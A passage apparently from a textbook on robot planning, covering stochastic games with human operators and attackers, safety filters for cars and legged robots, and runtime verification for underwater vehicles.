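Feng, Wiltsche and colleagues (2015), in *Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems Interacting With Human Operators*, worked out how to plan a drone's decisions when an operator on the ground makes some of them. A journal version, *Synthesis of Human-in-the-Loop Control Protocols for Autonomous Systems*, appeared in 2016. In their scenario, a drone watching a road network has to photograph up to six waypoints. It chooses most of its route and circles over each waypoint while the operator steers the camera. If a picture is poor, the operator orders another circle. At three of the waypoints, called checkpoints, the operator also picks the road the drone leaves by. Some roads cross restricted zones, where flying is dangerous or an adversary is more likely to spot the drone.

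A planner can treat the operator's choices as random or as the moves of a second player. If training logs or earlier missions show how often this operator picks each road, the planner can reasonably treat the choices as random, which gives an ordinary MDP. Without such records, or if the operator must be free to redirect the drone for unforeseen reasons, Feng and colleagues use a stochastic game. Leaving the operator's choices open in an MDP would not work, because the planner would make them itself, always in the drone's favour.

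### An operator who gets tired

In the probabilistic version, the operator's workload is low or high with equal probability. The chance of a good picture depends on the workload and on $k$, the number of camera tasks the operator has already done:

$$p(k)=\begin{cases}p(0) & \text{if } k<T,\\ f\cdot p(0) & \text{if } k\ge T.\end{cases}$$

Here $T$ is the number of tasks after which the operator tires, and $f$ is the share of accuracy that remains. In the baseline setting, $p(0)$ is 0.9 under low workload and 0.8 under high workload, $T$ is 10 and $f$ is 0.7. A fresh operator therefore takes a good picture with probability 0.85 on average and needs about 1.2 attempts, while a tired one needs about 1.7. A circle takes 10 time units and a stretch of road takes 60, so tiredness adds only about 5 time units per waypoint. This is consistent with the results of Feng and colleagues, who varied the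 settings and found that fatigue mattered less than the operator's initial accuracy, and that the operator's habits in choosing roads mattered most.

The combined model of drone and operator had around 60,000 states, which was small for PRISM even in 2015. Since $k$ is part of the state, the policy allows for tiredness without replanning. However, the model estimates tiredness only from the number of tasks, so if the operator starts the shift exhausted, $k$ still starts at zero and the predicted mission time is too short.

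For a mission of three waypoints, the fastest plan took about 400 time units and entered restricted zones 0.75 times on average. Avoiding the zones altogether took at least 1,040 time units. The probability of entering a zone at least once cannot exceed the average number of entries, so the fastest plan guarantees only that this probability is at most 0.75.

The best plan can also depend on the operator. Feng and colleagues compared two operators on the same three waypoints, with fuel as the only objective. The first always avoids restricted zones, and the best plan takes a long detour that uses 8 units of fuel. The second tends to send the drone through a restricted zone, and the best plan then uses only 5. If the second operator took over mid-flight, neither figure would apply.

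All the operator data in the study are fictional, although Feng and colleagues chose them to follow trends in research on human performance. The results show how strongly a mission can depend on its operator, but not that the predictions hold for any real operator.

### The operator as a second player

In the game version, the operator may choose any road at a checkpoint and any angle at which to approach or leave a waypoint. As in the turn-based games introduced earlier, the planner maximises the probability of success in the drone's states and minimises it in the operator's. If the objective is to minimise expected time, the planner minimises that time in the drone's states and maximises it in the operator's. Feng and colleagues use the worst case because it places no restriction on what the operator does, not because they believe operators are hostile.

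Suppose the drone can fly through a checkpoint or around it. At the checkpoint, the operator picks one of two exits. The mission succeeds with probability 0.98 from one exit and 0.70 from the other. If the drone flies around the checkpoint, the operator makes no decision and the mission succeeds with probability 0.90.

| Operator picks the bad exit | Success through the checkpoint | Success by the bypass |
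|---|---|---|
| with probability 0.1 | 0.952 | 0.90 |
| with probability 0.3 | 0.896 | 0.90 |
| always | 0.70 | 0.90 |

If the records give the bad exit a probability of 0.1, an MDP planner calculates a success probability of 0.9 × 0.98 + 0.1 × 0.70 = 0.952 and sends the drone through the checkpoint. A game planner compares the worst cases, 0.70 for the checkpoint and 0.90 for the bypass, and chooses the bypass. Its guarantee of 0.90 holds however the operator's behaviour at the checkpoint changes, whether through tiredness, a change of shift or new orders. When the operator behaves as the records predict, however, the bypass lowers expected success by 0.052. The two routes are equally good when the bad exit has a probability of 2/7, or about 0.29, so the checkpoint remains the better choice if the records are moderately wrong, although the 0.952 figure would then be inaccurate.

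A completely free operator can also prevent the mission from ever finishing. In the road network, the operator could send the drone round the same three waypoints forever. Feng and colleagues therefore introduce a delegation probability $d$, with which the operator leaves the choice of road to the drone. If $V(r)$ is the value of leaving by road $r$, the value of a checkpoint is

$$d\,\max_r V(r)+(1-d)\,\min_r V(r).$$

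With $d=0.8$, the checkpoint in the example has a value of 0.8 × 0.98 + 0.2 × 0.70 = 0.924, so the drone should fly through it. This assumption is weaker than a full set of road probabilities and does not depend on a particular map. A team could estimate $d$ from how often an operator delegated during training, but the guarantee fails if the operator starts to delegate less.

In the experiments, missions were faster with more delegation. With no delegation, the expected mission time in the game was around 3,500 time units, several times longer than in the probabilistic model. Much of this difference comes from guarding against an operator who always picks the least helpful road, which few real operators would do.

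Feng and colleagues suggest a compromise between an MDP, which allows a single probability distribution over the operator's choices, and an unrestricted game, which allows all of them. Their "admissible operating region" is a set of distributions from which the operator's choices may come. If the records show that the operator picks the bad exit with probability at most 0.2, the worst case through the checkpoint is again 0.924. The designer can find which corner of the region limits the mission most, collect data on how operators behave there, shrink the region if the data permit, and solve the game again.

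The guarantee then holds only while the operator stays inside the region, which is hard to check during a mission. In five choices, an operator at the limit, with a 0.2 probability of picking the bad exit, would pick it three or more times in about 6% of cases, so even that record would be only moderate evidence that the operator has changed. The car in the next section has a similar problem because it must infer other drivers' intentions from a few seconds of movement.

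### Attackers who tamper with commands

Assuming the worst case is more realistic when the second player is an attacker. Niu and Clark study an adversary who tampers with the commands that control a robot. They model this as a Stackelberg game, in which the defender commits to a policy first and the adversary studies it before deciding how to attack. The defender looks for the policy with the highest probability of satisfying a temporal-logic mission when the adversary responds in the most damaging way.

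Committing first need not be a serious disadvantage, because the policy can include random choices. Suppose a drone can take a northern or a southern road, and the attacker can interfere with commands on only one of them. The probabilities of success are:

| | Attack on the north | Attack on the south |
|---|---|---|
| Drone flies north | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Drone flies south | 0.8 | 0.4 |

If the defender commits to the northern road, the attacker interferes there and the drone succeeds with probability 0.5. Committing to the southern road gives 0.4. But if the drone chooses each road with probability 0.5, it succeeds with probability 0.65 whichever road the attacker picks. This guarantee holds even if the attacker knows the odds, but it depends on the defender keeping the drone's random numbers secret. An attacker who learned the outcome of the draw in time would always attack the road the drone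 had chosen, and the drone's chance of success would fall to 0.45.

This is a single step of a concurrent stochastic game, in which both players move at once without seeing each other's choice. For a whole mission, the planner builds such a table in every state. The entry for the drone's action $a$ and the attacker's action $b$ is the expected value of the next state, and the planner replaces the usual maximum or minimum with the value of the table:

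$$V_{n+1}(s)=\operatorname{val}\Big[\sum_{s'\in S}P(s,a,b,s')\,V_n(s')\Big]_{a,b}.$$

Solving a linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem, gives this value and the best probabilities for the drone to use when choosing at random. In turn-based games, by contrast, neither player needs to randomise to achieve the best probability of reaching a goal.

The game covers an attacker who changes tactics during the mission, because the planner minimises over everything the attacker could do in each state. But it assumes both sides know the current state, and an attack on the robot's sensors would undermine that assumption.

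### Sensors that fail on purpose

Kulkarni, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Qualitative Planning in Imperfect Information Games with Active Sensing*, consider a robot that at each step chooses an action and a group of sensors to query. Each sensor covers part of the map and reports whether the robot is there. The attacker knows the robot's true position and can block some of the readings. The robot detects missing readings but attributes them to an unreliable network. Kulkarni and colleagues ask from which states an attacker can guarantee that the robot never reaches its goal, even though the robot calculates that it will arrive with probability one.

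A drone that can circle safely while it waits for a reading will eventually get it with probability one if readings fail at random, even at a failure rate of 0.99. But an attacker who can block every reading can keep the drone circling forever. A probability-one guarantee therefore holds despite large errors in the assumed failure rate only if the failures are random.

In the paper's running example, a robot may arrive in either of two places after its first move. Each place requires a different action, and the wrong action leads to a trap. Without sensors, the robot cannot reach its goal with probability one. With two working sensors, it can determine which place it is in, but if one reading fails, it may again be unable to tell the places apart.

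To find the robot's strategy, Kulkarni and colleagues pair each true state with the robot's belief, the set of states consistent with everything it has observed. The robot cannot see the true state, so its strategy must choose the same action in all pairs with the same belief. The algorithm first finds the beliefs from which the robot would reach the goal with probability one if failures were random. It then holds the robot's strategy fixed and looks for a sequence of attacks that defeats it.

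This analysis can show a designer which sensors need the most protection. It does not address how a robot should recognise an attack during the mission. Its results are also only qualitative, so it treats a state from which the robot reaches the goal with probability 0.999 the same as one from which it succeeds half the time, because in both cases the probability is below one.

### Games with uncertain probabilities

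The games so far let the opponent choose its moves freely but assume that the probabilities of each move's effects are known exactly. *Robust Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (He and Parker, 2026) replaces each probability with an interval, as in an interval MDP. In a game between two opponents, "nature" chooses the probabilities from these intervals to help the attacker. For each pair of actions, the planner finds the probabilities that are worst for the drone and enters the resulting value in the table. It then solves the table as before. If every entry in the table for the two roads could be up to 0.05 too high, the drone should still choose each road half the time, but its guarantee would fall from 0.65 to 0.60.

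He and Parker prove that the game's value is the same whether nature chooses before or after the players. The planner can therefore fix the worst probabilities once per step instead of recomputing them for every strategy. On their benchmarks, which include two robots crossing a grid, solving the game with uncertain probabilities took less than twice as long as solving it with exact ones. The largest models had over two million states. Wider probability intervals give nature more choices at each step, but they can make the computation converge in fewer iterations.

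Games in which the players have different but not opposite goals are harder. He and Parker look for a pair of strategies from which neither player would gain by deviating, whatever the true probabilities are. Such a pair may not exist, even if every game with exact probabilities from the intervals has one. If none exists, the algorithm stops without a plan. Their method also took much longer on these games, and the largest it solved within two hours had about 400,000 states.

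The tests measure speed and show how the guarantee weakens as the intervals widen. He and Parker made the intervals by adding a fixed margin to the benchmarks' probabilities, so the results do not show how wide the intervals should be for a real drone.

In theory, even turn-based games with exact probabilities are harder to solve than MDPs. Linear programming solves an MDP in polynomial time, so the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. For turn-based stochastic games, *Improved subexponential analysis of the Random-Action-Removal algorithm for 2-player turn-based games* (Zwick, July 2026) gives a better bound than before, but it still grows faster than any polynomial. *Algorithms with Smoothed Polynomial-Time Complexity for Deterministic Discounted-sum and Mean-payoff Games* (October 2026) describes a polynomial-time algorithm as a major open question even for two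 kinds of game without chance. Such descriptions now go out of date quickly. *Open No More* (Fortnow, 2026) reports that OpenAI released solutions to 372 major open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science in a single night that October.

The theoretical gap has had little effect on robot planning, because value iteration usually works well on games too. Endless missions such as patrols need an extra step. *A Direct Reduction from Stochastic Parity Games to Simple Stochastic Games*, by Berthon, Katoen and Zhou, gives a polynomial-time translation of games with such missions into games about reaching a goal.

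### How many disturbances a plan survives

An unrestricted opponent may be too pessimistic a model even when nobody knows how often things go wrong. In *Resilient Strategies for Stochastic Systems*, Grover, Zubia and colleagues (2026) propose counting disturbances instead. A disturbance is an event that overrides the robot's chosen action, such as a gust of wind that pushes a drone sideways. The "breaking point" of a strategy is the smallest number of disturbances that can reduce its probability of success or safety to the required threshold or below. In their example, a drone can reach its target by a path beside some trees or by one farther from them. Both paths are certain to succeed in calm air, but only the path farther from the trees can withstand a gust.

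This can change the plan in the checkpoint example. Suppose the drone meets five checkpoints in a row, each with its own bypass, and count every bad exit as a disturbance. If the drone bypasses all five, it succeeds with probability 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. If it flies through them all and the operator chooses badly every time, that probability drops to 0.17, so an ordinary game planner takes the bypasses. But if the operator chooses badly at most once, flying through all five succeeds with probability at least 0.70 × 0.98⁴, or about 0.65. If the probability of success must be above 0.6, the checkpoint route has a breaking point of two, while the bypass route fails even without a disturbance.

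To find the best strategy against a limited number of disturbances, Grover and colleagues add the number $i$ that may still occur to the state. After the robot chooses an action, the opponent either lets it proceed or uses up one disturbance $d$, which has its own transition probabilities $P^D$. For reaching a goal, this gives

$$V(s,i)=\max_a\min\Big\{\sum_{s'}P(s,a,s')V(s',i),\;\min_d\sum_{s'}P^D(s,d,s')V(s',i-1)\Big\},$$

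with only the first sum when $i=0$. The best action can depend on $i$. Suppose the drone has passed two checkpoints and three remain. If the one bad choice may still come, it should bypass them, for a guarantee of 0.73 instead of 0.67. If the bad choice has already happened, it should fly through them and succeed with probability 0.94. The robot must therefore be able to recognise a disturbance when one occurs.

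The breaking point can also be measured as an average number of disturbances. Suppose a first gust sends a drone into the trees with probability 0.5, and a second gust is certain to do so if the drone is still flying. The mission requires a probability of arrival above 0.4. One gust lowers the probability only to 0.5, so the worst-case breaking point is two gusts. An opponent who always sends the first gust, and sends the second one time in five when the drone is still flying, lowers the probability to 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. This violates the requirement with an average of only 1.1 gusts. Grover and colleagues obtain the same values, 2 and 1.1, in a small abstract example. They recommend the worst-case count when a few rare disturbances could be critical.

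Some strategies fail only if the disturbances never stop, for example when the wind has to keep pushing the drone away from its target. For these strategies, Grover and colleagues measure how frequent the disturbances must be to cause failure. They can compute this average breaking point in polynomial time for a given strategy that does not depend on history, while their algorithm for the worst-case count may take much longer. The work includes no experiments, so how well the method scales to robot missions is still unclear. The method also counts all disturbances equally, whether a gust moves the drone one metre or ten.

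### Moves missing from the game

A game covers every combination of only those moves that its designers included in the model. In the road-surveillance game, the operator can choose any road at a checkpoint but cannot order the drone to land or take control between waypoints. Feng and colleagues list slow responses and loss of situational awareness as future work. They also describe an accident in which an operator told a Global Hawk drone to taxi at 6 knots, but its automated mission software accelerated it to 155 knots. The drone left the runway and crashed. Their game does not include such a failure because its drone always carries out the operator's choice.

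Intervals do not solve this problem because He and Parker keep the rule that they cannot add transitions. An exit missing from the original game is therefore also missing from the game with intervals. Counting disturbances lets designers avoid specifying how often they occur, but designers must still specify what each disturbance can do.

Giving the opponent more moves can never raise the guaranteed value and often lowers it. If the checkpoint has a third exit with a success probability of 0.20, the worst case there falls from 0.70 to 0.20, while the bypass stays at 0.90. If the operator can also recall the drone at any time on either route, the guaranteed probability of success is zero on both. Designers therefore have to decide which moves are plausible enough to include.

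When an unforeseen move occurs in flight, the planner can add it to the game and solve the game again, but the original guarantee may be lost, as it was for the parcel robot after the spill. Controller synthesis without probabilities has the same limit, because its guarantees also cover only the environment in its model. A later section applies this method to a drone with a new mission.

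## A car that learns other drivers' intentions while avoiding collisions

The designers of the drone in the last section could study its operator's habits before the mission, but a car meets strangers and has only a few seconds to work out what each of them will do. If it guards against everything they might do, it may never get across a busy junction, but if it acts on its best guess, it will sometimes be wrong at speed. *Deception Game* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) computes driving policies that account for what the car will learn about the other person in the next few seconds.

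In the main example, the car cannot tell whether a person crossing the road is walking or riding a Segway, a two-wheeled motorised platform. A pedestrian crosses at up to 2 metres per second and can turn back. A rider crosses at up to 8 metres per second, but only in one direction.

### The reach-avoid game

In a reach-avoid game, one player tries to bring a system into a target set without entering a failure set, and the other tries to prevent this. Here the target is the stretch of road beyond the person, and the failure set contains all collisions and off-road positions. Positions and speeds are continuous, and the game has no probabilities. The opponent chooses the person's movements and any bounded disturbances, such as sensor noise.

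The designer describes the two sets by margins. The target margin $\ell(x)$ is zero or more exactly when state $x$ is in the target, and the safety margin $g(x)$ is negative exactly when $x$ is a failure. The value of the game satisfies the Isaacs equation, the counterpart of value iteration for such games:

$$V(x)=\min\Big\{g(x),\;\max\big\{\ell(x),\;\max_{u}\min_{d}V(f(x,u,d))\big\}\Big\}.$$

The car chooses $u$, the opponent chooses $d$, and $f$ gives the next state. The innermost part finds the action with the best worst-case outcome for the car. The maximum with $\ell(x)$ lets the game end once the car is in the target. The outer minimum caps the value at the smallest safety margin along the way, so reaching the target cannot make up for an earlier collision. If $V(x)$ is zero or more, the car can reach the target safely whatever the opponent does within its limits. This guarantee is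 deterministic, and $V(x)$ is a margin (in metres, say), not a probability.

Suppose the person is 6 metres from the car's lane and the car needs 2 seconds to get past. A pedestrian covers at most 4 metres in that time, so the car can go first with 2 metres to spare. A rider could cover 16 metres and reach the lane before the car is past, so the car has to give way.

A safety filter uses the value to supervise an ordinary planner. Before the car carries out a proposed action, the filter computes the worst value that could follow. If that value is at least zero, the car takes the action. Otherwise, the filter replaces it with the best action in the game. A filter does for continuous motion what a shield does for a finite model. *DualShield* (2026) describes a filter for a car among human drivers. It measures positions relative to the car, so one computed value function works in many traffic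 scenes. Its game requires the car to keep a distance but sets no target to reach, so the value doesn't show whether the car will reach its destination.

### Adding the car's beliefs to the game

A car that does not know the person's type and guards against both types throughout would still have to allow for a sudden dash at 8 metres per second after watching someone stroll for ten seconds. Hu and colleagues instead add the car's belief $b$, a probability for each type, to the state of the game. The next state includes both the new positions and the belief the car will hold after its next observation.

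The belief limits what the opponent may do. For each type $\theta$, the designer specifies a set $U_\theta(x)$ of possible movements. The opponent may use the movements of every type that the car still considers likely enough:

$$\hat U(x,b)=\bigcup_{\theta:\;b(\theta)\ge\epsilon}U_\theta(x).$$

Suppose the threshold $\epsilon$ is 0.2 and the car starts with even odds between a pedestrian and a rider. If each observation of slow walking is twice as likely from a pedestrian as from a rider, the probability of a rider falls to 1/3, then 1/5, then 1/9. After the third observation, the probability is below the threshold, so the opponent in the game can no longer move at 8 metres per second. If the person later behaves like a rider, the probability rises and the faster movements return. The value function already accounts for such reversals because the game includes all future belief updates.

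Both players can therefore gain an advantage by influencing what the car learns. The opponent can alternate between the two styles of movement to keep the car uncertain. In one simulated run it did this for more than four seconds, until the car steered left and provoked a movement that revealed the opponent was a pedestrian. The car then turned right and passed in front of the pedestrian.

Hu and colleagues prove that from any state with a value of zero or more, the car can reach the target without a failure if every movement of the other person lies within $\hat U$, a condition they call the inference hypothesis. This condition excludes a natural kind of deception, in which a rider imitates a pedestrian until the probability of a rider drops to 1/9, and then accelerates. The game excludes that acceleration, and the car corrects its belief only afterwards. Lowering $\epsilon$ makes this deception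 harder, and at zero the car always guards against every type.

The guarantee also depends on how the car learns, since the rule for updating beliefs is part of the game. If the manufacturer installs a new prediction system, the old value function no longer applies to the car.

### What is left when the value is learned

Programs can solve the Isaacs equation on a grid only when it has a few variables. A grid with 50 points per variable has about 300 million points for five variables and about 4 × 10³⁰ for 18. Hu and colleagues solved a simplified crossing with five variables almost exactly. For the full version, which has 18 variables and nine possible destinations for the person, they used the reinforcement learning method from *ISAACS* (2022), which trains a driver and an adversary against each other in simulation.

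They compared their policy with three others. The first considers only the most likely type. The second, a "contingency" policy, permanently drops types below the threshold and guards against the rest. The third, a robust policy, always guards against all types. Each figure below is the share of 1,000 simulated crossings that ended in a collision or off the road.

| Solution and opponent | Most likely type | Contingency | Robust | Deception Game |
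|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, hypothesis holds | 11% | 3.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Grid, hypothesis broken | 16.4% | 3.7% | 0% | 3.3% |
| Learned, hypothesis holds | 40.7% | 31.2% | 22.3% | 5.7% |
| Learned, hypothesis broken | 62.5% | 51.3% | 8.1% | 36.4% |
| Learned, ordinary pedestrian or rider | 10.3% | 6% | 5.2% | 0.5% |

The results on the grid agree with the theorem. The new policy was as safe as the robust one and faster, averaging 4.73 seconds instead of 6.27. That is close to the 4.49-second average of the policy that relies on its best guess. When the opponent could also act like types with a probability as low as 0.05, the failure rate rose to 3.3%.

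Hu and colleagues state that the proof no longer applies when policies are learned. Their policy failed in 5.7% of the crossings in which the opponent kept to the rules. The robust policy failed more often against the restricted opponent (22.3%) than against the unrestricted one (8.1%), which is odd because a worst-case opponent can only gain from having more moves. These opponents had trained against a different driver, so neither was the worst case for the robust policy, and its failure rates may understate the danger.

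The practical case for the new policy is still strong. Against the restricted opponent, the robust policy failed or exceeded the 10-second limit in 84.6% of the crossings, compared with 5.9% for the new one. Against people who simply headed for a destination a little erratically, the figures were 54.5% and 0.7%. But when the hypothesis broke down (fourth row), the new policy failed more than four times as often as the robust one.

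Hu and colleagues also tried a neural network that predicts traffic, with 64 possible trajectories for the other driver and 200 variables in total. A planner that replanned from the latest predictions at every step failed all the tests against an adversarial driver because it did not account for the driver's ability to change those predictions. The learned policy passed the tests that Hu and colleagues show, but these cover only one intersection and a few starting positions.

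Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Learning in Robotics*, distinguish three levels of safety: guaranteed constraints, constraints that hold with a stated probability, and constraints that a method merely encourages. The exact game is at the top level and the learned policy at the bottom. Hu (2026), in *Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference*, shows how to bring it back up to the middle level by testing. Run the filtered car $N$ times in simulation and count the $k$ failures. If

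$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{N}{i}\epsilon^{i}(1-\epsilon)^{N-i}\le\beta,$$

then the true failure rate is at most $\epsilon$, with confidence $1-\beta$. (This $\epsilon$ is a failure rate, not the belief threshold.) With 438 failures in 20,000 runs and $\beta=10^{-5}$, Hu certified a safety rate of 97.34% for the crossing.

Most of the failures followed from wrong beliefs. The inference hypothesis did not hold in 475 runs, and 338 of these (71%) ended in failure. Of the other 19,525 runs, only 100 (0.5%) failed. Hu therefore trained a classifier to predict from the starting situation whether the hypothesis would hold, and certified the filter only where the classifier predicted that it would. This raised the certified rate to 99.21%. The classifier rejects about one situation in twenty, and in those the car has to hand over to a human driver or a more cautious filter, so part of the improvement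 comes from excluding hard cases.

The certificate holds for one fixed opponent and does not cover the worst one. It also assumes that the car's actions do not change the distribution of encounters, which is awkward for a car that steers left to see how people react. Hu acknowledges both limits. The certificate also covers only ten seconds. If encounters were independent, a car that met such an opponent 100 times at the certified rate would fail at least once with probability 0.55.

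Some filters give even weaker guarantees because they bound the risk at each moment separately. *Safety-critical Control Under Partial Observability* (2026) describes a belief-based filter designed to bound the risk over a whole mission instead.

### Simulating the worst opponent at run time

Another response to the lost guarantee is to rely less on the learned value and simulate the game before each decision. *Gameplay Filters* (Nguyen, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) does this for four-legged robots, whose motion takes 36 variables to describe. It first trains a fallback policy to keep the robot on its feet and an adversary to push it over, using an extension of the ISAACS method. The robot is on flat ground, and the adversary may push anywhere on its torso with up to 50 newtons of force.

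About 3.5 times per second, a computer simulates the next three seconds. The simulated robot starts with the action its planner proposes and then switches to the fallback policy, while the adversary pushes it throughout. The planner keeps control if the simulated robot reaches a stable, low stance without falling; otherwise, the fallback policy takes over.

This has an advantage over a learned value function, whose errors are hard to trace. The simulation uses the actual fallback policy and a physics engine, so most of the remaining uncertainty concerns the adversary. If the physics engine is accurate and the simulated robot falls, some permitted push would make the real robot fall unless the filter intervenes now. A simulation in which the robot stays up is much weaker evidence, because a better adversary might have toppled it.

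In the hardware tests, people pulled the robots with a rope. A Ghost Robotics S40 stayed up in 7 of 10 runs with the gameplay filter, in 4 of 10 with a filter that used the learned value directly, and in none without a filter. In the gameplay filter's three failed runs, the pull peaked at 52.7 newtons or more, just outside the limit used in training. On sloping ground with foam mounds, which were not part of training, the robot completed all 10 runs with the gameplay filter, compared with 5 of 10 for each alternative. Ten successes in 10 runs are still compatible with a failure rate of up to about 26%.

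A second robot, the Unitree Go2, stayed up in 8 of 10 runs and fell only at forces above 100 newtons. With the manufacturer's own walking controller it stayed up in 7 of 10, so the tests show little difference between the two controllers on that robot. *MAGICS* (2024), which trains the two players using a method with a convergence proof, reports that a Go2 withstood pulls peaking above 120 newtons during a 25-second test.

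Nguyen and colleagues then trained new adversaries in simulation, each to exploit one controller. The gameplay filter kept the robot upright in 84% to 89% of 1,000 games against random pushes, but in only 3% against the adversary trained to beat it. The original adversary was far from the worst opponent, so success against it in simulation is weak evidence of safety. They conclude that their filter should not be the only safeguard where a failure would be catastrophic.

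*Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2026) identifies one cause of such weaknesses. The adversary learns to defeat the fallback policy, but a filter also has to judge other actions, for which a different disturbance may be worse. The paper proposes training another adversary that responds to arbitrary actions. Even a perfect adversary would cover only the disturbances the designer allows. In *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026), for example, a robot learns its filter from simulated runs in a learned world model. Training cuts off runs that stray too far from the data and keeps both the world model and the model of its uncertainty fixed.

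### Reaching the goal and staying there

The exact Deception Game guarantees completion as well as safety. Under the inference hypothesis, the car will get past the person, but there is no deadline. Waiting in a safe place can have the same value as driving on, so the car needs a tie-breaking rule, as in ordinary value iteration. The guarantee also ends on arrival, so the car may reach the target in a position from which it can no longer avoid a crash.

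In the gameplay filter, the "target" is the stable stance. A robot that kept returning to this stance would satisfy the filter without delivering anything, so the filter offers no completion guarantee. The target is there for safety, because a simulation that checked only for falls would miss any fall just beyond its lookahead. In one set of simulations, the gameplay filter prevented every fall even with a lookahead of only 10 steps, though it intervened more often. A version that checked only for falls did worse at short lookaheads than the walking controller with no filter. Interventions also take time. On the uneven ground, successful runs averaged 41.2 seconds with the gameplay filter and 16.4 seconds without a filter.

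*Winning a Won Game* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) presents a filter that protects the mission's goal as well as the robot's safety. The method first computes the states from which the robot can stay safely in the target for ever, then solves a reach-avoid game with those states as the target. The paper compares this filter with one that only avoids failure and one for the ordinary reach-avoid game, using 1,000 simulated runs per filter. Miniature cars had to overtake slower ones, and a four-legged robot had to jump a 25-centimetre gap while an adversary pushed it.

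| Filter | Races without a collision | Overtakes per race | Robot crossed the gap | Robot crossed and stayed safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid | 98.2% | 1.00 | 0.8% | 0.7% |
| Reach and avoid | 56.8% | 3.59 | 87.4% | 63.3% |
| Reach, avoid and stay | 98.0% | 9.63 | 89.7% | 86.9% |

The filter that only avoided failure kept the cars safe but left them stuck behind slower traffic. With the ordinary reach-avoid filter, the robot crossed the gap but often fell after landing. Oh et al. also show the new filter working on a real robot.

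Their theorem guarantees that if the robot starts in a state from which it can win, the filter keeps it in such states, whatever planner the filter supervises. Once the robot enters the states where it can stay indefinitely, it remains there, but the filter does not force it to enter them. A planner that never tries to overtake can therefore stay behind the slower car for the whole race without violating the guarantee. The theorem also requires exact values, and Oh and colleagues learned theirs, so in the experiments it serves as a design principle rather than a guarantee.

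Whether the robot finishes therefore depends on how well the planner works with its filter. In *Turning Safety into Competence*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) train the filter first, then train the planner with the filter in place so that the planner learns which actions the filter will allow. Their robots play a game in which each tries to reach the other's end of a small field without falling, leaving the field or causing a collision. In simulation, this approach won more often than eight other safe reinforcement learning methods, and the robots also played against a person. Wu and colleagues prove that if the filters are perfect and both players use only safe actions, any equilibrium of the filtered game is also an equilibrium of the original game. Most drivers on the road come close to using only safe actions, but the result does not cover a driver who is willing to crash.

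## An underwater robot whose plan is verified again during the mission

The office robot's planner has no rule for deciding whether a mission is still acceptable when new data lower the chance of finishing it. An underwater vehicle needs such a rule more urgently, because it works out of reach of its operators while its sensors degrade and its battery drains. Run-time verification provides one. The vehicle monitors itself, updates the parameters of a probabilistic model, and runs a model checker to see whether the requirements still hold. If they don't, it switches to a configuration that meets them.

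*Self-Adaptive Software Needs Quantitative Verification at Runtime* (Calinescu, Ghezzi and colleagues, 2012) proposed repeating verification at runtime for software in general. Before a system goes into service, its engineers show that its specification $S$ and their assumptions $D$ about the environment together imply the requirements $R$. If the environment changes to $D'$, the proof no longer applies. The software therefore has to estimate $D'$ from its own observations and check whether $S$ and $D'$ still imply $R$. If they don't, it has to find a new specification $S'$ that, together with $D'$, implies $R$.

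One example is a medical service that analyses patients' data and raises an alarm after 12% of successful analyses. If an analysis fails with probability $y$ and an alarm fails with probability $x$, a failed alarm follows an analysis with probability $(1-y)\times 0.12\times x$. For $x=0.04$ and $y=0.0015$ this is 0.0048, just within the limit of 0.005. If the estimate for $x$ rises to 0.042, the result is 0.00503, which is over the limit, so the software has to choose another alarm provider. A model checker can derive such formulas before deployment, so each later check takes almost no time.

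Patients can also trigger the alarm themselves. If one of their alarms fails and raises the estimated failure rate, the software can change provider before an analysis has to trigger the alarm. Calinescu and colleagues call a violation found this way "predicted" rather than "detected".

### Sensors that slow down

Gerasimou, Calinescu and Banks were the first to apply the method to an underwater vehicle, in *Efficient Runtime Quantitative Verification Using Caching, Lookahead and Nearly-Optimal Reconfiguration*. Their vehicle measures a property of the sea, such as its salinity, with several sensors. It must take at least 20 accurate measurements per 10 metres, and the sensors may use at most 120 joules over that distance. A configuration specifies the vehicle's speed and which sensors are switched on.

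*UNDERSEA* (Gerasimou, Calinescu and colleagues, 2017) presents a public simulator of this vehicle. The simulator's numbers illustrate how a check works. One sensor takes 5 readings per second, using 3 joules for each, and its readings become less accurate as the vehicle speeds up. Suppose 80% are accurate at 2 metres per second. This configuration then only just passes the check, with the sensor taking 25 readings over 10 metres, 20 of them accurate on average, and using 75 joules.

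If the sensor slows to 3 readings per second, the vehicle can expect only 12 accurate readings. The vehicle could reduce its speed to 1.25 metres per second, where 87.5% of readings are accurate, and get 21 accurate readings using 72 joules. It could also keep its speed and switch on a second sensor, which takes 4 readings per second and uses 2.4 joules for each. If that sensor is equally accurate, the two together provide 28 accurate readings using 101 joules, including 8 joules to switch on the second sensor.

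Both configurations pass, so the choice depends on how the designer weighs energy against speed. In a similar example, *Stochastic modeling, analysis and verification of mission-critical software and business processes* (Gerasimou, Mason and colleagues, 2015) scores each valid configuration by adding its speed to 200 divided by the energy it uses per 100 metres. Cutting energy use from 400 to 200 joules then raises the score as much as going half a metre per second faster.

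The requirements apply to averages, so individual stretches can fall short. Even if the vehicle takes exactly 25 readings on every 10-metre stretch, fewer than 20 will be accurate on about 38% of the stretches.

The simulator's sample mission file has 21 speed settings. With three sensors, there are 168 configurations, and the reference controller uses PRISM to check them all. Six sensors would give 1,344 configurations and a model with up to 7⁶ = 117,649 states. Gerasimou, Calinescu and Banks ran a check every five seconds in simulated missions with up to six sensors, which leaves little time for each check. To save time, they reuse recent results, verify some configurations before they are needed, and accept a configuration that is nearly the best.

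### Rates for events that have never happened

It is much harder to estimate how often a vehicle will wreck something if it has never done so than to estimate the rate of a sensor that takes several readings per second. *Bayesian learning for the robust verification of autonomous robots* (Zhao, Gerasimou and colleagues, 2024) addresses this problem for a vehicle that inspects the chains anchoring floating wind turbines to the seabed. If marine growth covers a chain, the vehicle can clean it with a high-pressure water jet. An attempt may succeed, fail, or cause catastrophic damage to the chain or the vehicle. After a failure, the vehicle can try again or move on to the next chain.

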